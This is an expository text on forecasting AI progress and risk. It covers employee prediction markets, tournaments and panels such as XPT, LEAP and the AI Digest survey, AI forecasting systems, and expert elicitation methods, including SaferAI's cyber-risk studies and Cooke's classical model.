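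Google started again in 2020 with a market called Gleangen. *Mantic Monday*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions in about a year. Anyone can propose a question, and moderators rewrite the unclear ones. Traders compete for play money and a place on a leaderboard. The most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office. Despite this participation, the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to the prices.

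### Would one work at an AI company?

Google, a leading AI company that develops the Gemini models, already has an internal prediction market called Gleangen. Dan Schwarz, who created it, described it in Asterisk in 2026 as Google's current market. Most of its questions are confidential, and the public accounts of it don't mention any about the dangers of AI.

An employee market has an advantage over a public one because the employer can cover the losses from trading against insiders. On a public exchange, other bettors bear those losses and may leave. Inside a company, the employer can fund a program that takes the other side of every trade, and whatever the program loses is what the employer pays for the information. The logarithmic scoring rule caps that loss, even if everyone who trades already knows the answer.

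But the prizes are tiny compared with what employees own. Suppose an employee has $2 million in company shares and expects a delayed launch to reduce their value by 5%, or $100,000. If betting against a dangerous test result reduces the chance of a delay by 0.1 percentage points, the bet protects $100 of the employee's wealth on average, as much as an active trader at Google could expect in prizes. Employees who want the launch delayed would be tempted to bet the other way. At Google, knowledgeable people outside a project corrected the optimism of those inside it, but at an AI company those outsiders would probably own shares too. Bigger prizes would encourage honest trading, but they would also give staff more reason to influence the outcomes.

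Markets are harder to use when only a small team has the information. If only five people know the results of a test and the market is open to 500 others, those others can infer most of what the five know when the price jumps from 10% to 80%. If the company keeps the others out, the market has only five traders. Hewlett-Packard's three smallest markets, with 7 to 12 active traders, missed by 49%, 53% and 10%. Three markets are too few to prove that size was the cause, but the company's researchers looked for an alternative. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) combined individual predictions using a formula that adjusted for each person's attitude to risk. In its experiments, this was far more accurate than a small market or the best individual. An AI company with five informed people should therefore ask each of them for a probability. A market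 wouldn't keep them anonymous anyway, since colleagues could easily guess who had moved the price.

Rare harms remove the feedback that made Google's traders better. Suppose the true risk of some incident is 1%, and one trader always says 1% while another always says 3%. The better trader's expected advantage in Brier score is (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 per question, but luck gives that advantage a standard deviation of about 0.004, ten times as large. The average advantage would be twice its standard error only after about 400 settled questions. Google ran up to 30 questions a quarter, so this would take more than three years even if every question concerned a rare harm. Until then, the company couldn't tell which trader to trust, and the worse one would have little reason to quit.

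An employee market is better suited to routine safety work that many people know about. An AI company could ask whether its safety tests will finish before the planned launch date, whether outside testers will get past a new safeguard within a week, or how many serious incidents staff will record this quarter. These resemble the questions Google's staff learned to forecast well, and they settle often enough for traders to learn from their mistakes. The company should expect early prices to be too optimistic, especially about deadlines. Its board should decide whether the market stays open, rather than the executives responsible for the launch, who have the most to lose from an unfavorable forecast.

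## How well have forecasting panels and tournaments predicted AI?

An organiser who can't run a useful market can ask a selected panel of forecasters instead. How much to trust their answers depends largely on how accurate earlier panels were, and enough of those panels' AI forecasts have now resolved to give a rough idea.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants first answered alone. They then argued in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another mixed team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

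The tournament's organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For questions about the distant future, they paid people for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts about AI. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The institute ran its smaller 2023 project, with 22 sceptical and concerned participants, to find out why.

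By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Four of those 38 were about what AI systems could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
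| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

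So the experts expected more technological progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect deeper knowledge of AI, but may also reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot of progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The choice of questions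 somewhat favored the formulas, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly.

### Whom to trust about 2100

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-run forecasts to believe, as the organisers had hoped it would. With 169 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would be hard to tell from chance, so a weak link is possible, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

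A policymaker therefore can't use short-run accuracy to choose between the 0.38% and 3% estimates, though one may still be better than the other. Short-run accuracy is still useful for deciding whom to leave off a panel, because the gap between participants and the public was large.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the same advances in language models produced all four results. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the probabilities in the table makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3, which is only weak evidence about who better understood the speed of AI progress.

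Differences over how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive also explain little of the disagreement about extinction. One XPT question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports median forecasts of 1% by 2030 and 74.8% by 2100 from superforecasters, and 9% and 87% from AI experts, though only five experts answered.

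Suppose that AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its AGI estimate gives the implied risk if AGI does arrive:

- superforecasters: 0.38% / 74.8% ≈ 0.5%;
- experts: 3% / 87% ≈ 3.4%.

If the superforecasters accepted the experts' probability that AGI will arrive this century, their extinction estimate would rise only from 0.38% to 0.44%. Most of the gap between the two groups' extinction estimates comes from disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives, and no benchmark result is direct evidence about that. The calculation ignores the possibility that AI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner, because people would have less time to prepare.

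More XPT questions settle in 2030, including the AGI forecast for that year. The results will show whether forecasters who were accurate over eight years have different views about 2100 from those who were not.

### The AI Digest survey

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 were a very different group, found mainly through posts on X and the AI Digest's own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

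Apart from the questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings, the survey covered five benchmarks, the companies' revenue and public opinion.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
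| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts for such a fast-moving field. The median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, slightly too high on SWE-bench, and too low by 13 points on OSWorld and 20 on Cybench. Some respondents had help because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already reached 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench. On Cybench, many wrongly expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, and some made the same mistake about OpenAI's risk ratings.

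The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came about because revenue grew nearly five times in a year, which even this unusually bullish group didn't expect.

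Selection probably explains some of the difference between this survey and the XPT. People who follow an AI newsletter and expect human-level machines within a few years are unlikely to give rapid progress on a mathematics test only a 9% chance. The AI Digest's respondents also had an easier task, because they were forecasting about one year ahead instead of two or three and had seen ChatGPT and its successors, which XPT participants had not.

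Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. The survey therefore gives organisers no reason to recruit the most bullish people available. Respondents' interest in AI also seems to have made them worse at forecasting public opinion, where the median forecast was more than three times too high. They may have assumed that other people were starting to worry about the same things.

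### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month. It includes AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly has a big advantage over one-off surveys, since the institute can see who was right and check what else those people believe.

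In the June 2026 results, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If such an event happens, experts thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then.

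Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, in two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
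| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Faster progress raises the long-run risk fivefold in these forecasts. That suggests the speed of AI progress affects the risk more than the XPT figures imply, and that people who misjudged the speed should also revise their risk estimates. Experts mostly explained the increase by saying that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

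Getting a single estimate out of the table requires a probability for each world. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier survey the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate world lies somewhere between the other two, the total by 2100 is between

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% ≈ 3.8%

and

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% ≈ 7.8%.

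This falls between the XPT superforecasters' 2% and the XPT experts' 12%, but it is a rough figure because it mixes averages with medians and combines results from different surveys. The 23% is also open to dispute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. The 23% is therefore best read as the chance that the rapid scenario fits better than the other two, not the chance that everything in it comes true.

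Cybercrime is a more promising subject for the panel because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. They were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, though only one of these forecasts can be scored.

### LEAP's record so far

Few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines, but some forecasts have already turned out too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who is a member of the panel, compared several of these forecasts with what happened. The coding result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

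| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
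| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task lengths in the second row come from METR, which measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five solved, and each extra problem adds nearly 7 points. Still, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

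FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison between the panel and the AI Digest's respondents, who were mostly junior enthusiasts. In the second half of 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. Months earlier, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast that AI would reach 40% by the end of 2025, and it did. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. The AI Digest's respondents therefore beat a carefully recruited panel that had more recent information and was forecasting a later date. This is only one benchmark, but it is the best evidence here that the choice of participants matters.

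The table probably makes LEAP look worse than it is. A forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low, but it can't prove too high until the year ends, so most errors counted this early are underestimates. The same bias affects contracts that can settle early only as Yes. Todd also points out that LEAP's forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

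### AI systems as a cheap panel

An AI forecasting system is usually a leading language model plus a program, called a scaffold, that guides it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says that using one is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive. It still costs far less than human forecasters. The most successful entrants in one Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own research. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and can take weeks.

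AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, the best language model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters did better, at 0.081 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably caught up. The leader, from the company Cassi AI, was ahead of the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The difference is small enough to be chance and fits equality better than an AI lead, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

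Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the comparison was unfair. It points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Teams of forecasters who talk to each other usually do better than individuals, so humans might come out ahead again in a new contest. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

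A more important criticism for AI risk is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for each market question. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a forecaster would do by simply repeating the price. Converted to Brier scores adjusted for difficulty, the results on market questions are:

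| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 0.24 |
| The same models, with the price | 0.10 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few of so many entries would look good by luck. Dominus still thinks it is fair to take the leads of Cassi and the superforecasters more seriously, because other people had singled out both before the analysis. If so, each probably adds some information beyond the price.

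The test models in the second row had no access to news, so a full forecasting system without a market price would presumably do much better than 0.24. But most AI risks have no market, or only a thin one whose price traders may have left uncorrected for months. An AI system that relies on prices will then have a bad price or none, and ForecastBench scores don't show how well it would forecast in those cases.

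In a live contest on questions its staff write, Metaculus scores ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The bot team trailed by an average of 11.3 points a question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is indistinguishable from zero, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

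When Metaculus combined all 274 bots instead of the top ten, the team did no better and trailed the Pros by 12 points. Many of those bots were weak, and bots that run on the same few language models are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two bots had a correlation of 0.5, combining a hundred equally good bots would reduce error only about as much as combining two independent ones.

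AI systems have a clear advantage in how much they can read. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. This speed makes it practical to update hundreds of AI risk forecasts whenever a company publishes a new safety document, though it doesn't give forecasters access to unpublished ones.

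### The forecasts that missed AI's own progress

AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Alexander. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one of them. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American reported that this was the second of the seven problems to be solved.

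Other groups had also thought such a result unlikely to come soon.

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd, as a LEAP panellist | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus users, on a question opened in October 2024 | Median date of December 2035, at one point |

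The rows don't all describe the same event. LEAP's question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts substantial help from AI as well as a full solution, which makes the 10% forecast look worse. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof from September 2026 could take years to meet that standard, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denies this. The 2035 forecast could so turn out less wrong than it looks, though its 17 forecasters surely didn't all allow for journal delays.

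Panels also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In the institute's LEAP survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Within five months, AI had matched the baseline, though not beaten it. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a straight line through the institute's October 2025 data had pointed to parity in November 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of those who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI. Still, straight-line extrapolation did better than the panel, and it had done at least as well as the XPT's participants.

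### Are forecasters systematically wrong about AI?

Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. Good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The best argument for their view is that forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together. Benchmarks, revenue and mathematical results all depend on how fast the underlying models improve, so one unexpectedly fast period can make many forecasts too low.

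Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster answers ten questions, and each outcome has a 25% chance of landing in the top quarter of the forecaster's range. If the questions are independent, the chance that eight or more land there is about 1 in 2,400. If a single cause drives all ten, the chance is 1 in 4. Counting the misses in a list like Todd's therefore exaggerates the case against the forecasters.

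Todd's account of his errors fits this explanation. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was reasonable, but it guaranteed that he would be wrong in the same direction on nearly everything, whichever trend continued.

Some forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group that expected very fast progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%, though its revenue forecast was too low. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. He estimates that the task lengths people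 extrapolate from METR's tests are 33 times what OpenAI has measured on its own internal work, and 41 times Google's figure.

A single fast period can excuse one round of low forecasts, but it can't easily excuse the XPT in 2022, the revenue forecasts for 2025, LEAP in late 2025 and the Millennium forecast in summer 2026, because each group could see that earlier forecasts had been too low and adjust. Most panels have underestimated benchmark progress and revenue growth often enough that an organiser should expect it to happen again. There is no comparable evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's effects on society. They overestimated public concern and were about right on employment. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that even people with excellent records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics and culture.

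The easiest correction is to show panellists a trend line before they answer and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why. The line has to be on a suitable scale. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although it is a doubling and may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. But trend lines exist only for things that someone has measured for years, which rules out deaths from AI accidents and how much AI helps people make bioweapons. Adding a few points to a catastrophe forecast because the same people underestimated AI's scores on a mathematics test would be a guess.

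The leaders of AI companies did better than the panels. They have predicted much faster progress than LEAP's panel, and Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's judgement is informal and rests on a few public statements by people who gain when investors believe them. But the leaders had also seen models that no panellist had, which may be why their forecasts were more accurate.

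## How is private expert elicitation done, and can its results be trusted?

Private elicitation can turn what AI company insiders know into numbers that other people can examine. The nuclear industry has used expert elicitation on a much larger scale than the AI field has. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a study of accident risks at five American nuclear power plants in which several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

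### One elicitation from start to finish

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed examples. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked a human panel to assess one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment.

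They began by breaking the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected annual loss. In an invented example, 100 groups each attack 10 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, so the expected loss is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million.

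Suppose AI brings in 20% more groups, lets each group attack 50% more often, raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, and increases the damage by 10%. The loss rises to about $32 million, although no single change looks dramatic. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates each of the four factors by 50% will put the total about five times too high.

The chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into the network and running the malicious program. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. They estimated the risk without AI using police, government and industry data, mostly from before criminals had widely adopted AI.

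The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. A full set of answers covered ten factors at five levels of difficulty, or 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a written reason. The organisers shortened the list by skipping any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time.

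For each estimate, the experts privately gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their disagreements in an online session run by superforecasters, and revised their answers in private.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. The values in each round come from the same expert because some people are more worried than others about everything. If the computer mixed one expert's high figures with another's low ones, they would partly cancel, and the result would look more certain than it is.

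The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. The best AI of late 2025 raised the models' estimates of expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Comparisons are probably more reliable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still show the same safeguard helping most.

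### How a small panel can split in two

An earlier SaferAI pilot covered a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware against a large company with help from AI. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts' estimates were 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the benchmark's hardest tasks.

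Those figures come from only five complete sets of answers. The organisers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. The organisers then discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question.

The experts worked in two groups, and each settled on its own theory. One thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard hacking puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that such puzzles had little to do with real operations, which are messier. On the fourth of five tasks, one member of the more worried group moved from 40% to 55% after a short discussion with two colleagues, who both ended at 60%. The panel's average therefore reflects closer to two opinions than five. An organiser can reduce this problem by forming more groups, and should report each group's answers separately.

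The participants also asked whether the model could solve a task reliably or only once, how well the victim was defended, and how long the criminals had. People who agreed about AI would still give different estimates if they made different assumptions about any of these. The discussion was useful for finding such gaps, but participants had only 15 minutes for each task, including reading time.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

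Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and explain their reasons, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Because the summary is anonymous, experts have less reason to defer to senior colleagues. Three rounds typically take three to four months. The main complaint is that the method rewards agreement. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, argues that Delphi panels and committees try to remove uncertainty by forcing experts to agree, when the disagreement may be the most useful finding.

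SaferAI used a variant called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts talk to one another directly, but only to clear up the wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning. They don't have to agree, because the organiser combines their final private answers mathematically. The pilot shows that their answers can still converge.

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, requires the organiser to check whether the experts are good at estimating, which neither of the other two methods does. The check seems necessary, because fewer than a third of the individual experts gave statistically accurate answers across 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*.

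### Testing the experts

The organiser first asks each expert test questions from the field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three numbers that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times over 20 questions.

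The calibration score measures how far the expert departs from that pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. If N is the number of questions, p is the expected share of true answers in a range and s is the actual share, the organiser calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four ranges of s log(s / p).

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, approximated using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose 20 answers split 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have a split of 4, 6, 6 and 4 and score 0.006.

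Calibration alone would let a vague expert count for as much as a precise one, so the model also has an information score. For each question this is

the sum over the four ranges of p log(p / r),

where r is the share of the whole scale that the range takes up. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those numbers spread the probability evenly. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The organiser averages this over the questions.

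An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The illustrative panel below uses a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0, as calibration is below the cutoff | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

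Expert B gave the most precise answers but was too often wrong. If A, B and C put the chance of some AI-enabled attack at 10%, 1% and 4%, the weighted estimate is 8.4%, compared with a plain average of 5%. The organiser usually sets the cutoff by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

When experts give ranges instead of single probabilities, the organiser should average their probability distributions, not their percentiles. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging percentiles a common and severe mistake. It would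 be especially misleading on AI risk, where experts often fall into two distant camps.

### Does weighting by performance work?

In an early comparison across 45 studies, the model's weights beat equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison scored the weights with the same formula and questions used to produce them.

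A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the forecast on the rest. Early tests of this kind had mixed results. In one, by the decision analyst Robert Clemen, performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Clemen removed one question at a time and scored the forecast on it. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) argues that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and this forecast is then scored on the removed tail.

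Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies and found the same in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that chance couldn't explain how much the real experts differed in quality.

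On the held-out questions, performance weights had a worse average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54). They scored higher overall because their forecasts were much more precise, and the scoring formula multiplies calibration by precision. Someone setting a safety limit might prefer a vaguer forecast that is less likely to exclude the truth. The advantage of performance weights was also largest in studies where one expert received all the weight, which would be hard to defend publicly on a question about catastrophic risk. Cooke, who invented the model, co-wrote both studies.

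Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the panels' central estimates were to the truth, which the model doesn't directly reward. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights, instead of averaging their best guesses, cut the typical error by about 32%. Using performance weights as well brought the total reduction to about 39%. Most of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges, which any organiser can do without test questions. The comparison used the same questions that had set the performance weights, so it probably overstates their benefit.

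The calibration score assumes that test questions are independent, but a single surprise can make an expert wrong on many questions about AI. For example, twenty questions about benchmark scores in one year would mainly test whether an expert had guessed the pace of AI progress that year. When Calleo simulated test questions with a common cause, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

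An organiser should therefore mix questions about AI with others on topics such as cybercrime losses, laboratory success rates and how quickly companies fix software flaws. Unpublished results from new laboratory trials would make particularly good test questions. If the trial of AI assistance had been used this way, virologists who badly overestimated the novices would have had their views on the next step towards an epidemic count for less. Still, no test question can show who is right about a kind of attack that has never happened.

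Recruiting more experts may not help much either. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' single-number forecasts are sometimes wrong by enormous amounts. He also shows with simulated data that the average of such forecasts may never converge as the panel grows. Taking the median instead would help. The problem is most likely to affect open-ended quantities, such as the number of attacks or the damage they do, where SaferAI's experts also disagreed most.

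### Simulated experts

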